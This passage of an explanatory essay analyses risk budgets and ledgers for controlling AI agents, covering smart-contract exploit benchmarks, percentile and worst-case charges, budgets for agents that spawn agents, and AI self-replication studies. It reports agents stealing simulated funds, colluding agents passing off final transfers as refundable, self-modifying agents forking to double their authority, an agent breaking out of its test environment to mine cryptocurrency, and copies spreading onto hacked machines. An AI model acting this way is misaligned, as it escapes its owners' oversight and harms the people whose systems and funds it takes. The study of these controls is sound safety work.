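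Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, ran a similar test with newer models on 200 known cases.

| Model | Average cost per case | Simulated theft, all 200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.39 | $57.4 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $4.45 | $45.5 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.37 | $44.7 million |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.92 | $10.7 million |

GPT-5.5's runs cost $478 in total, or about $1 for every $120,000 of simulated theft. DeepSeek's model cost a fortieth as much to run as Google's and stole four times as much simulated money. A spending cap of $1 per case would have been well above the cost of DeepSeek's average run.

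These ratios overstate what an attacker could expect. Huang and colleagues told the agents which function was flawed and what type of flaw it had, and every case was based on a real theft. Xiao and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Running GPT-5 once on each contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 per run. GPT-5 found two new flaws worth $3,694 together, an average profit of $109 per flaw after subtracting the cost of the runs.

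The profit was small partly because the flawed contracts held little money. One of the two flaws was worth about $2,500 when the agent found it, but nearly $19,000 at the contract's peak a few months earlier. At that peak, the same run would have done more than seven times the damage at the same cost. Across their benchmark, Xiao and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between a flaw's complexity and the money it yielded, which seemed to depend mainly on how much the contract held. The real thefts in Huang and colleagues' collection varied widely in size, with a median of $49,000, a mean of $2.1 million and a maximum of $513 million.

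Xiao and colleagues started each agent with a million units of the blockchain's own currency, so capital was not a constraint in their tests. A real attacker would seldom have that much, but could borrow part of it with a flash loan.

### Capping the value at risk

A supporter of budgets could reply that all these ledgers should instead count the value that an action moves, without subtracting repayments, or limit the funds that any one contract may hold. This works against theft. If a contract never pays out more than $5 million a day, a thief who finds a flaw elsewhere in its code can take at most $5 million a day. Stolen money adds up, so the constant M is 1 again, as it was for Khan's token bills. Feichtinger and colleagues suggest that organizations run by token holders' votes could similarly bar any proposal from spending the entire treasury.

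Caps on lending are harder to rely on. NAVI Protocol's *Flash Loan* describes a lender on Sui that limits borrowing from each of its pools. By the rough formula above, a $500 million limit would have kept the Beanstalk attacker below two-thirds, but only if the attacker couldn't borrow from a second lender in the same transaction. Refunds split across separate ledgers have the same problem. In February 2020, the flash lenders' pools happened to be too small to fund the attack on Maker that *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* described, which acted as an accidental cap, but by 2022 an attacker could borrow a billion dollars.

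Limiting the funds in each contract has a similar weakness when many contracts share a flaw. Splitting $223 million among 223 pools would have made little difference at Cetus if all the pools used the same faulty function. MoveJay names three other Sui projects with related exposure. In one case in Xiao and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, largely because Opus also attacked other contracts and pools with the same flaw.

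A cap in dollars also needs a price for every coin. Mandin reports that the most common flash-loan exploits distort prices that other programs rely on, so a large loan could make the value moved look smaller than it is. Some actions move no money and so would not count toward the cap. If Beanstalk's voters had been able to change the cap, the attacker could have passed a proposal to remove it before taking the deposits. The cap would have to be one that no vote could change.

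A low cap on value moved would block many ordinary trades by honest users along with the thefts, since the average flash loan on Ethereum is over $3 million, by Mandin's figures. Basing voting power on token holdings at an earlier date, as Stephens recommends, would have stopped the Beanstalk attack without restricting anyone's borrowing.

Anyone who makes this reply concedes that the budget has to limit what other people could lose, and that the agent's own spending is a poor guide to those losses. The designer then has to know how much each action puts at risk before the agent takes it. This is unusually easy with a smart contract, because anyone can look up how many coins it holds, but an email account or a hospital's file server has no such balance.

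## The irreversibility budget: charging agents for the loss they may cause

A spending cap fails when a command that costs little does great damage. One remedy is to give the agent a budget for harm and charge each action for the harm it may do. *Delegation Risk*, from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on forecasting, proposes measuring and budgeting risk "just like compute or money". Each charge is the expected loss, which is the probability of damage times its size. The worked example is a research assistant made of three AI components, with a risk budget of $2,000 a month.

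| Component | Possible harm | Probability | Damage | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizer | Misrepresents a paper | 2% | $5,000 | $100 |
| Summarizer | Leaks private data | 0.1% | $50,000 | $50 |
| Code deployer | Deploys buggy code | 5% | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Code deployer | Deploys malicious code | 0.01% | $1,000,000 | $100 |
| Coordinator | Sends a task to the wrong place | 1% | $2,000 | $20 |
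| Coordinator | Grants excessive permissions | 0.5% | $100,000 | $500 |

The total is $1,770, which fits the budget. The example then adds a verifier that catches 99% of malicious code, which lowers the charge for malicious code from $100 to $1. This should bring the total to $1,671. *Delegation Risk* gives $671, apparently because it leaves out the $1,000 for buggy code, but a type checker would accept either figure.

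The institute's survey *Linear Logic for Delegation Risk Budgets* suggests giving such budgets a linear or affine type, so that no code could spend the same budget twice. The survey leaves two checks until the program runs: whether the amount is large enough, and whether the estimates behind it are accurate. It lists how to combine risk budgets across different systems as an open question.

An irreversibility budget uses the same arithmetic as a cash budget. In the Delegation Risk Framework's *Exposure Cascade*, a company's board accepts $5 million of expected harm and passes most of that budget down the hierarchy, until 200 employees have $3,000 each. This works as long as the damages add, but it doesn't account for harm that occurs only when two employees' actions combine.

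The probabilities may also be wrong. Three safety layers that each catch 90% of failures would let through 0.1% if they were independent. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Entanglements* gives an invented example in which shared blind spots let through 5% instead, making the real risk 50 times the estimate. A charge that assumed independence would be too low by the same factor. For systems that could cause a catastrophe, the framework's *Quick Reference* suggests a budget of at most $100 a year. That would permit a one-in-ten-billion annual chance of a $1 trillion loss, which is too small to measure.

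Another approach is to score each action by how hard it is to undo, as *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes for military AI agents. Scores range from 0, for actions such as reading a database, to 1, for actions such as sending an order to release a weapon. The scores add up, and when the total reaches the budget, the agent pauses until a human authorizes it to continue. In Sahoo's example, eight surveillance drones have a budget of 5 each and a joint budget of 25.

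No score can exceed 1, so a budget of 5 would cover five weapon releases, whether each killed one person or fifty. The scale therefore measures permanence better than harm, although Sahoo's example involves only surveillance and the commander sets the budget for each mission.

### Fifty purchasing agents and one price alert

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, use the same name for a budget that counts losses. They imagine a company with fifty purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line and limited to $50,000 per order. The company can tolerate $250,000 of unrecovered losses in a trading day. Normally the agents buy at different times and their losses stay below that amount. Then a supplier's price alert acts as a shared trigger, giving all fifty a reason to buy at once. Checks on single orders don't detect this because every order is within its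 limit.

The charge for an order is based on what the company would lose after cancellations, refunds and other recovery. In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, but sometimes much less. The charge is therefore the 95th percentile of the loss, an amount that losses exceed 5% of the time. In finance, this is called the value-at-risk. It is 52% of the order's value in the simulation, so a $15,000 order has an average loss of $3,750 but a charge of $7,800.

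A trusted gatekeeper handles each order as follows.

1. It works out the type of action from the tool and the request, ignoring whatever the agent calls it. If it cannot identify the type, it uses the most expensive one that matches.
2. It looks up the charge for that type.
3. It checks the ledgers of the agent, the agent's workflow and the whole company, and refuses the order if the charge would put any of them over budget.
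4. Otherwise it reserves the charge in all three ledgers. It does this in the same indivisible step as the check, so two agents cannot claim the same money.
5. It confirms the charge when the order goes through, or refunds it if the agent cancels.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler ran the simulation 300 times per setting, without refunds. With their parameters, the fifty agents propose about 24 orders in normal trading and about 125 during the much shorter burst after the alert. The table shows average losses as multiples of the $250,000 tolerance.

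| Agents | Local checks only | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | within tolerance | about 0.48 |
| 50 | 2.4 | about 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | about 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | about 0.48 |

With fifty agents, local checks let losses exceed the tolerance in all 300 runs, while the shared budget never did. The increase from 2.4 to 48 is proportional to the increase from fifty agents to a thousand, because the tolerance stays the same. In this part of the simulation, one agent's loss does not depend on what the others do, so the harm is additive, and local checks fail because nobody adds up the losses across agents.

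The shared ledger also limits an attacker who splits a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces. Local checks let the full amount through, while the ledger stops the transfers at $459,000, however small the pieces are. Reserving for losses in advance works better than reacting to them. A circuit breaker that halts the fleet when observed losses reach the tolerance allows losses of 2.2 times the tolerance if its information is delayed by the length of the burst.

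The budget reduces how much work agents can do. It admits only 14% of the orders in the burst, and once it runs out, ordinary purchases have to wait until it refills. Doubling the budget lets through more orders, but losses then exceed the tolerance in up to 33% of runs. The budget also limits losses only within each period, so irreversible losses can add up as it refills. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler spread a campaign over three budget periods, 72% of it got through.

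### When the charges are wrong

The ledger guarantees that the charges stay within the budget. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that this doesn't bound the real losses if the charges are out of date, miss a connection between losses or rest on a false description of an action. They tested several such faults.

| Condition | Runs over tolerance |
|---|---|
| Correct charges | 0% |
| Charges at half the correct level | 32% |
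| Colluding agents pass off final transfers as refundable | 77% |
| A shared trigger cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same trigger, with charges corrected a tenth of the way into the burst | 39% |

The gatekeeper is supposed to prevent false descriptions by identifying each action itself. The 77% therefore shows what happens if that protection fails.

The trigger that cuts recovery, perhaps because fifty agents all try to return the same goods, is harder to guard against. The average loss during the burst is then 75% of an order's value, but the charge is still 52%. By these averages, when the ledger shows the budget as fully spent, actual losses exceed the budget if more than about 54% of it went on orders made during the burst. Raising the charges helps only if it happens almost immediately. Correcting them a fifth of the way into the burst worked no better than leaving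 them unchanged.

Insurers use the term "accumulation risk" for this kind of connection, where one cause produces losses for many customers at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes it as the area where traditional actuarial methods help least. The paper rates this risk from AI as low or manageable for now, but predicts that this will change quickly as more companies depend on the same few AI models.

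To check whether agents act together, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of AI agents. The outside effect an agent caused, such as a payment or a deletion, depended mostly on the task and little on which agent performed it. In one test, researchers had hidden malicious instructions in material that agents with different tasks would read. On average, 84% of the runs that shared a planted instruction produced the same kind of outside effect.

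This supports the assumption that shared information leads many agents to the same action. It is weaker evidence about losses, because the tests didn't measure whether recovery gets worse when many agents get the same task or text. The tests also created that situation deliberately, by giving many agents the same task or the same planted text, so they can't show how often it happens in a real company. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's conclusion that correlated effects are "the common case" goes further than these data.

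The simulation also benefits from measuring all losses in dollars. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that there is no defensible way to convert an exposed customer record into money. They add that a bank can hold capital against a loss because money can later compensate for it, but nothing can undo the leak of a dataset. The permanence of a leak matters less for the irreversibility budget, which blocks actions in advance instead of compensating for losses afterwards, but the conversion problem still applies. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler allow a charge to list separate amounts, for example for money, data and legal exposure, but they did not test this.

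### Two charges of zero and a loss of 100

Percentile charges can fail even when every estimate is correct and the losses are independent. Suppose each of two actions has a 4% chance of losing 100 and a 96% chance of losing nothing. Each action's 95th-percentile loss is 0, so the ledger charges 0 for both.

The chance that neither loses anything is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%. That is below 95%, so the 95th percentile of the combined loss is 100. The charges don't reflect this because each one excludes the worst 5% of cases for its own action, and the chance that at least one excluded case occurs grows with the number of actions. An agent could take fifty such actions without using any of its budget, with an expected loss of 200 and an 87% chance of losing at least 100.

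Expected shortfall repairs this. It is the average loss over the worst 5% of cases, so it counts what happens beyond the 95th percentile. For one action, four of those five percentage points bring a loss of 100 and the fifth brings none, so the expected shortfall is

(4 × 100 + 1 × 0) / 5 = 80.

For the pair, there is a 0.16% chance of losing 200. The rest of the worst 5%, or 4.84 percentage points, consists of cases that lose 100. The expected shortfall is

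(0.16 × 200 + 4.84 × 100) / 5 = 103.2.

The two charges sum to 160, which is more than enough. Nagaraj and Lee explain that the expected shortfall of a sum is never more than the sum of the separate expected shortfalls, however the losses are connected. If a single event caused both losses, the joint expected shortfall would be exactly 160. The budget limits the average loss over the worst 5% of cases, so the pair can still lose 200.

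This protection can be too strict for a large fleet. If 1,000 agents each take one such action, the charges total 80,000. That total is right if a shared trigger makes them all fail together, but if the failures are independent, the joint expected shortfall is only about 5,300, and the ledger would refuse a lot of safe work.

The estimates also have to include the trigger. In the purchasing simulation, using expected shortfall calculated from normal trading would raise the charge from 52% to about 60% of an order's value. That would still be too low, because the average loss in the burst with poor recovery was 75%.

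*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) keeps percentile charges but makes them stricter. It sets each action's charge in advance, as an insurer would, and divides the permitted chance of error among all the actions. If the overall limit is 5% and there are two actions, each charge may have at most a 2.5% chance of being too low. The 97.5th percentile of each loss is 100, so the charges total 200, the most the pair can lose. With 100 actions, each charge would have to be high enough 99.95% of the time. Estimating that requires good data on events that happen once in 2,000 cases.

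### When one action changes what another costs

Expected shortfall helps when the total loss is the sum of the separate losses. Suppose a company has a database and one backup. Deleting either one alone causes a loss of 1, because somebody has to restore it from the other copy. Deleting both causes a loss of 100. These losses are certain, so each deletion's 95th percentile and expected shortfall are both 1, and the charges total 2 for a loss of 100.

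The first deletion was reversible because of the backup. A ledger that charges for the loss left after recovery therefore has to account for whether recovery is still possible, which can depend on what another agent did a minute earlier. A fixed reversibility score for each tool would not reflect such changes.

Nagaraj and Lee model a milder interaction, in which agents respond to each other. Each agent's harm includes a fraction λ (lambda) of the average harm done by the others. If u is the average harm that the agents would do without responding, the average with responses is

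u + λu + λ²u + … = u / (1 − λ).

When λ is 0.5, the harm doubles, and a designer who knew λ could fix the budget by doubling every charge. But at 0.9 the harm is multiplied by 10, and the multiplier grows without limit as λ approaches 1. Agents may also copy each other more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee show that this can make losses across a fleet rise together even if no outside event directly harms the agents.

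### Charging for the worst case

One rule bounds the total for any harm function. Charge each action for the largest increase in harm that it could cause, whatever had happened before:

c(a) = the maximum of H(S ∪ {a}) − H(S),

where S ranges over every set of other actions that could come first, including those of other agents. If the agents then take actions a₁ to aₙ, the total harm is the sum of the increases at each step. No increase is more than its charge, so

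H({a₁, …, aₙ}) ≤ c(a₁) + … + c(aₙ) ≤ B₀.

For the database, each deletion has a charge of 99, since either could destroy the last copy. A budget below 99 would prevent the loss, but it would also stop an agent from deleting an old backup while the database was safe.

The charge can also depend on how many actions are possible. In the example of the misleading messages, n messages do n² units of harm. If at most ten are possible, the tenth adds the most harm, 100 − 81 = 19 units, so the charge for every message is 19. If their number is unlimited, the harm added by each new message grows without limit, so no finite charge is enough.

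Secret sharing shows how much harmless work this rule can block. A cryptographer can split a secret into five shares so that any three reveal it and any two reveal nothing. In one method, the secret is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and the shares are five other points on the curve. Any three shares determine the parabola, but two are consistent with any crossing point.

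Suppose revealing a secret does 100 units of harm. Any share could be the third one published, so every share has a worst-case charge of 100. If a designer sets the budget at 99 to guarantee that harm stays below 100, the agent can't publish even one share. A budget of 250 would allow two, but it would also allow a single unrelated action that does 250 units of harm.

| Basis for the charge | Charges for the five shares, in order | What a budget of 99 allows |
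|---|---|---|
| Harm of the share alone | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | All five, so the secret leaks |
| Largest possible increase | 100 each | No shares |
| One third of the full harm | 33⅓ each | Two shares in total |
| Actual increase, given earlier shares | 0, 0, 100, 0, 0 | Two shares of every secret |

Charging 33⅓ per share is enough to bound the harm, because a leak takes three shares and a budget of 99 stops the agent after two. This is an improvement for one secret, but an agent might handle ten. Publishing two shares of each would be harmless, yet the charges would total 667, and the same budget would still stop the agent after two shares. No fixed charge avoids this problem, because whether a share completes a leak depends on which other shares have already been published.

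Charging for the actual increase solves this problem, as it did for the two halves of a key. The agent can publish all twenty shares, and the ledger blocks the third share of any secret. But the ledger has to record which shares are public, which secret each one belongs to, and how many shares reveal a secret. If the designer wrongly believes that a leak takes four shares, the ledger charges 0 for the third one and the secret gets out.

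Chen's system uses charges of this kind and sets each one based on the agent's history. Its guarantee covers interactions between actions as long as each charge is high enough to account for the extra loss they cause. The system sorts actions into seven classes by what they do. If an agent splits one large refund into five small ones, the system counts them together. It charges nothing for reading data, adding new records or making small payments, although reading draws on a separate budget. Chen leaves full protection against data theft to other safeguards.

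Chen tested the system in four settings, including a database and customer refunds. The reserve needed to release half of the agents' authority to act ranged from 289 to 6,457 units, so a budget that suits one setting may be far too high or low in another. Some actions also bind outsiders, such as emailing a customer or filing a legal document. Chen calls these the hardest to insure because the system cannot reverse them by itself. If the charge for such an action exceeds the budget, the system refers it to a human.

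## Progressive risk vesting: a probability budget for agents that create agents

Charges that depend on an agent's history work only if the ledger has the whole history. That is harder to ensure when agents create other agents, because nobody knows in advance how many there will be or which of them will ask to do something irreversible. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proposes a probability budget for this setting, called progressive risk vesting. The designer defines a catastrophe and sets the highest acceptable probability of one, and each risky action uses up part of it.

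### A tree for compute and a tree for authority

Wang's example is a coding agent that has to repair a live online service. It creates helpers to diagnose the fault and draft a fix, and they may create helpers of their own. Most of them work in a sandbox, such as a copy of the code with no network access, where outside controls make the catastrophe impossible. These sandboxed helpers use compute but none of the risk budget. Eventually one helper asks for access that would let it affect things outside the sandbox, such as a password or the right to deploy its fix. Wang calls granting such a request an activation, and only activations draw on the risk budget.

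The agents therefore form two family trees. The sandbox tree grows whenever an agent creates a helper, while the authority tree grows only when a helper receives the right to act. A trusted gatekeeper controls the authority tree and handles each request as follows.

1. It records which agent is asking, that agent's ancestors and the exact action, so that nobody can alter the request later.
2. It rejects anything that fixed rules forbid.
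3. It works out a certificate, which is an upper limit on the chance that this activation causes a catastrophe. That limit is the charge.
4. If the charge is more than the remaining budget, it refuses the request or asks for a narrower one.
5. Otherwise it deducts the charge and authorizes one execution, in a single indivisible step.

Khan's library refunds unused tokens, but here the charge is not refunded once the action has gone ahead, and a retry needs a new charge. Requests approved by a human still go through the same steps. An agent can pass part of its budget to its children under Ye and Tan's delegation rule, with probability in place of tokens.

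Charging for agents when they are activated, rather than when they are created, lets the parent compare more candidates. Suppose the budget is 5% and the charge is 1% per agent. The parent can compare only five candidates if every new agent incurs the charge, but it can compare any number and activate the best one if only activation does. Wang simulated 200,000 tasks in which the parent could judge the candidates only roughly. The best number of candidates was five when charging at creation and 14 when charging at activation, and the larger search improved the average result by about 6% after subtracting a penalty for searching. The candidates were random numbers, so the 6% is weak evidence about real agents. But charging only for activated agents can never use more of the budget, because they are a subset of the agents created.

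### The theorem and its proof

Number the activations in the order in which the gatekeeper approves them. Hᵢ is the event that activation i causes a catastrophe, and aᵢ is its charge. Fᵢ₋₁ is everything the gatekeeper knows just before approving it, including the information that led the parent to choose this request. The total budget is δ (delta). The theorem has two conditions:

- P(Hᵢ | Fᵢ₋₁) ≤ aᵢ for every activation, so the chance of catastrophe given the history is at most the charge.
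- a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … ≤ δ in every possible run.

If both hold, the chance that any activation ever causes a catastrophe is at most δ.

The proof starts from Boole's inequality, also called the union bound. For two events,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B),

so the chance of at least one is never more than the sum of the two chances. The same is true of any number of events, which gives

P(H₁ or … or Hₙ) ≤ P(H₁) + … + P(Hₙ).

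Each P(Hᵢ) is the average of P(Hᵢ | Fᵢ₋₁) over all the histories that could come before activation i. By the first condition, this is at most the average of the charge aᵢ. The right-hand side is therefore at most the average of a₁ + … + aₙ. That total is at most δ in every run, so its average is too. Since this bound holds for every n, it also holds for an endless sequence of activations.

The proof works whether or not the failures are independent, because Boole's inequality holds for any set of events. Suppose 100 activations each have a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe, so that the charges sum to 1%. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 0.995%. If a single cause makes all the activations fail together, the chance is 0.01%. The chance is highest, at exactly 1%, when no two failures can happen in the same run.

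### Certificates that take the history into account

An earlier objection to budgeting probabilities was that neither action's probability includes the leak of a split key. A conditional certificate does include it, because once the piece L is public, the charge for publishing R is 1 and the gatekeeper refuses. But this works only if whoever calculates the certificate for R knows that L is public and that the two pieces fit together. A certificate calculated for R alone would be 0, which would break the first condition, so the theorem would no longer apply.

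The same goes for a shared trigger. In the earlier example of 100 agents that each have a 1% chance of failing, the owner could absorb ten failures but not eleven, so the gatekeeper can activate ten agents at no charge. The eleventh needs a charge of 1% if one trigger makes all the agents fail together, but the charge can be almost nothing if the failures are independent, because the probability that all eleven fail is then 1 in 10²². The theorem doesn't assume independence, but somebody who assumes it when calculating a certificate can understate the risk by a factor of 10²⁰.

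Certificates can also be wrong because of how a parent selects agents. Wang gives an example in which half of the candidates are harmless and each of the others has a probability 2r of causing a catastrophe. A monitor that can't tell them apart reports a risk of r for every candidate, which is correct on average. But the parent may know more than the monitor and seek authority mainly for the difficult or suspicious branches. If it chooses only from the risky half, each activation has a risk of 2r but a charge of r.

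With r at 1% and a budget of 5%, the gatekeeper would approve five activations. If their failures were independent, the chance of a catastrophe would be 9.6%, almost twice the budget. Agents that create agents can repeat this selection at every level. If each of three levels kept only the riskier half of its candidates, the final risk could be eight times the average.

Wang's theorem assumes valid certificates but does not show how to produce them. A trained monitor's score is not a valid certificate by itself. Testing is slow when the permitted risk is small. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance of a catastrophe is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 independent runs without one. Those runs would also have to be selected in the same way as real requests, and an attacker who changes tactics afterwards could invalidate the result.

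### Agents and harms outside the ledger

The theorem covers only the activations that the gatekeeper approves. It assumes that sandboxed agents cannot cause the catastrophe, so an agent whose sandbox has an overlooked network connection could cause one without using any of the budget. Sandboxed agents might also produce pieces of work that are harmless until someone combines them.

Another limit is that the budget covers only the harms included in the definition of a catastrophe. If the definition includes only leaks of customer data, the gatekeeper can correctly assign a charge of zero to a faulty update that shuts down a hospital.

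The ledger also leaves out other organizations' agents. If a thousand companies each keep to a budget of 0.1% and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 63%, even though each company's guarantee holds.

Agents within a single company can also escape the accounting by changing their own software. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, describe an agent that is allowed to spend 100 units and produces two revised versions of itself. (This is Chu Wang, not the Wang who proposed progressive risk vesting.) Each version passes inspection, so a rule that checks successors one at a time grants each of them 100 units, and together they can spend 200.

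Replacement and rollback have similar problems. If the new version starts before the old one stops, both can act for a while. If the owner restores an earlier version, its old record may bring back a budget it has already spent. Two versions can also divide permissions between them. If one can read private data and the other can send messages outside the company, they can leak the data together even though neither could do so alone.

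Zhu and Wang propose one ledger for the whole population of agents. When an agent forks, its successors divide its remaining budget. A replacement retires the old version and activates the new one in a single step. A restored version counts as a new agent and gets none of the spent budget back. To prevent divided permissions from combining, a checkpoint compares each complete action, including the data and its destination, with the authority of a single agent.

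A test program made the expected decision in all 64 cases. Zhu and Wang also prove that the method conserves authority if every relevant action goes through a registered checkpoint, but the actions of an agent's copy running on a stranger's computer would not go through one.

### The authority reproduction number

Wang also studies how risk grows if nothing limits the size of the authority tree. This depends on the authority reproduction number, R_A, which is the average number of children that receive authority from each agent that has it, similar to the reproduction number for infections. If each agent with authority creates m candidates on average, and each candidate receives authority with probability s, then R_A = m × s. If m is 3 and s is 0.25, R_A is 0.75, so authority tends to die out even though each agent with authority creates three candidates on average.

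Suppose each agent with authority has the same small chance p of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. Call p the local risk, and let h be the chance that neither an agent nor any of its descendants ever causes one. The agent itself must be harmless, which has probability 1 − p, and so must the line of descent from each child. If the number of children with authority follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, then

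h = (1 − p) × e^(R_A × (h − 1)).

The total risk is 1 − h, using the largest solution between 0 and 1.

| Local risk | Total risk, R_A = 0.9 | Total risk, R_A = 1.0 | Total risk, R_A = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.073 | 0.135 | 0.594 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.014 | 0.583 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000010 | 0.0014 | 0.583 |

Making each agent 100 times safer reduces the total risk about 100-fold when R_A is 0.9, but only about 10-fold when R_A is 1.0. When R_A is 1.5, the total risk hardly changes.

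If each agent with authority creates an average of 0.9 more, the average tree contains 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 of them, so a local risk of 0.0001 leads to a total risk of about 0.001. At an average of 1.0, every tree still dies out, but a few become very large first. About 0.8% reach 10,000 agents, which makes a catastrophe more likely than not at that local risk. The total risk is about √(2p), where p is the local risk, or 0.014 in this case. At 1.5, about 58% of trees never die out. In a tree that grows forever, even a tiny local risk eventually produces a catastrophe, and making the agents safer only delays it.

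Real trees eventually stop growing. If a tree with R_A = 1.5 stopped after ten generations of descendants, it would have 171 agents on average and a total risk of at most 1.7%. A ledger also stops the growth. With a budget of 1% and a charge of 0.01% per activation, the gatekeeper approves at most 100 activations, whatever R_A is. Wang's theorem therefore holds both below and above the threshold, but above it the agents are much more likely to exhaust the budget and leave work unfinished.

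Wang calls the branching model a diagnostic, because real agents often share software and fail together. If there is a 1% chance of a shared defect that is certain to cause a catastrophe, the total risk is at least 1%, even if R_A is low and each agent is otherwise nearly perfect.

### When a spending cap stops self-replication

The same threshold applies to AI systems that copy themselves onto other computers. Here the reproduction number is the average number of working copies each copy makes before it stops running.

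A cap on money works if every copy has to pay for its compute from one shared budget. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models able to copy themselves run on a single processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and that each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make. Suppose an agent has $100, rent is $2 an hour, and every copy makes another each hour. After five hours there are 32 copies, which have used $62 of rent. The remaining $38 can't keep them all running for a sixth hour. The $100 buys only 50 hours of computing in total, no matter how the copies divide it. A cap on total computing hours would work the same way.

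The copies have to split the original $100, as Zhu and Wang's forked agents do, because if each copy had its own cap, total spending could grow with the number of copies.

Even under a shared budget, copies that earn income can keep multiplying. Suppose a copy earns $60 a day, pays $48 a day in rent, and can set up another copy for $100. If copies run for ten days on average before somebody shuts them down, each saves $120, enough for 1.2 new copies, and the population grows. If they run for only five days, each saves enough for 0.6 of a copy, and the population dies out. The original budget affects only how many copies there are at the start. A cap on all spending would still hold if the copies could pay only through the owner's ledger, but not if they could open accounts elsewhere.

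Tests suggest that getting money and compute is among the easier parts of replication for current systems. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to acquire resources, make copies of oneself and adapt to new challenges. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues later divided replication into 86 tasks for a test suite called *RepliBench* (2025). The tasks cover obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing them on new hardware and keeping the copy running. The five models they tested succeeded at many parts of the process, but none posed a credible threat of replicating itself.

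The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked 11 of the suite's 20 groups of tasks. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best success rate rose from under 5% for models from early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining compute and money, and were weaker at installing copies and keeping them running. The tasks are simplified and separate, so the scores don't show that a model could do everything in sequence without anyone noticing. But they suggest that a designer shouldn't rely on a copy being unable to obtain money.

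An agent can also use its owner's hardware to earn money. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes a December 2025 study in which scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an experimental agent broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

### Copies on stolen computers

An AI copy that breaks into other people's machines doesn't have to pay to rent servers. In May 2026, Air and colleagues tested whether AI agents could find a flaw in a web server, take control of the server and install a working model on it. Excluding runs in which the model refused, the success rate rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The Claude agents installed copies of Qwen3.5, a model with publicly available weights, because they had no access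 to their own weights.

A smaller open model, Qwen3.6-27B, installed its own weights in 33% of runs. In a separate demonstration, it spread from one machine to three others across three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help after the first prompt.

These are success rates per attempt, so they correspond to s in Wang's formula. The reproduction number also depends on m, the number of machines each copy attacks. At 33%, a copy would need slightly more than three equally easy targets to make one new copy on average. In tests where the agent also had to start the next copy's attack, the rate was 6%, which would require about 17 targets. Time is unlikely to be the main limit, since Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, long enough for 240 one-hour attempts.

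Suitable targets are much scarcer in practice than in the experiment. The servers in the experiment each had one easy flaw, no active defenses and login details stored where the agent could find them. The researchers also gave the agent the target's address. Outside the experiment, a copy would have to find poorly protected servers with powerful enough processors, which Air and colleagues consider the likely bottleneck.

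A worm, or self-spreading program, can partly avoid this bottleneck if weaker machines borrow computing power from stronger ones. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built one that used an openly available model and tested it on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses. In seven days it spread to an average of 20.4 machines and produced up to seven generations of copies. Machines without suitable processors sent their model queries to infected machines that had them. Because the compute was stolen, each new infection cost the attacker nothing. If a copy costs c dollars, a budget of B dollars limits the total to B / c copies, but when c is zero the budget sets no limit. An AI company couldn't cut off the worm's access to the model either, since the model ran on the infected machines.

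The newest study used much cheaper hardware. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested small models on household devices at Anthropic in October. One small model got itself running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. They estimate that small models may be able to replicate on such devices within months, although a population might take days to double. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, reports that a larger model, GLM-5.2, spread to all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials.

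In those trials, the researchers left a connection to each device open without a password, so they call the results an upper bound. According to Saxton, they also write that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports a more basic objection, that the model controlling the experiments ran elsewhere. If so, shutting down that model would have stopped the spread, so the trials don't show that a population could sustain itself on household devices.

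The reproduction number for copies like these depends on how many vulnerable machines they can reach and how quickly people remove the copies. Guan and colleagues recommend better detection, automated repair of security flaws and stricter separation between parts of a network. Each could reduce the number of new infections per copy, which a spending cap would not affect.

A risk budget can still help when an agent asks its gatekeeper for access that would let it create a copy outside the ledger. Wang requires the certificate for any continuing permission to cover everything that follows from it, including, in this case, the actions of every descendant. Suppose each outside copy makes 1.5 more on average and has a 0.0001 chance of causing a catastrophe. The supply of vulnerable machines would eventually limit the growth, but by the time 10,000 copies existed, the chance of a catastrophe would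 be about 63%. If there is a 58% chance that the first copy's descendants don't die out early, the charge for letting it out would have to be at least 0.37. A gatekeeper with a budget of 1% would have to refuse, even though the first copy's own risk is only a hundredth of that budget.

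## The asteroid laser: harmless outputs that have a large effect together

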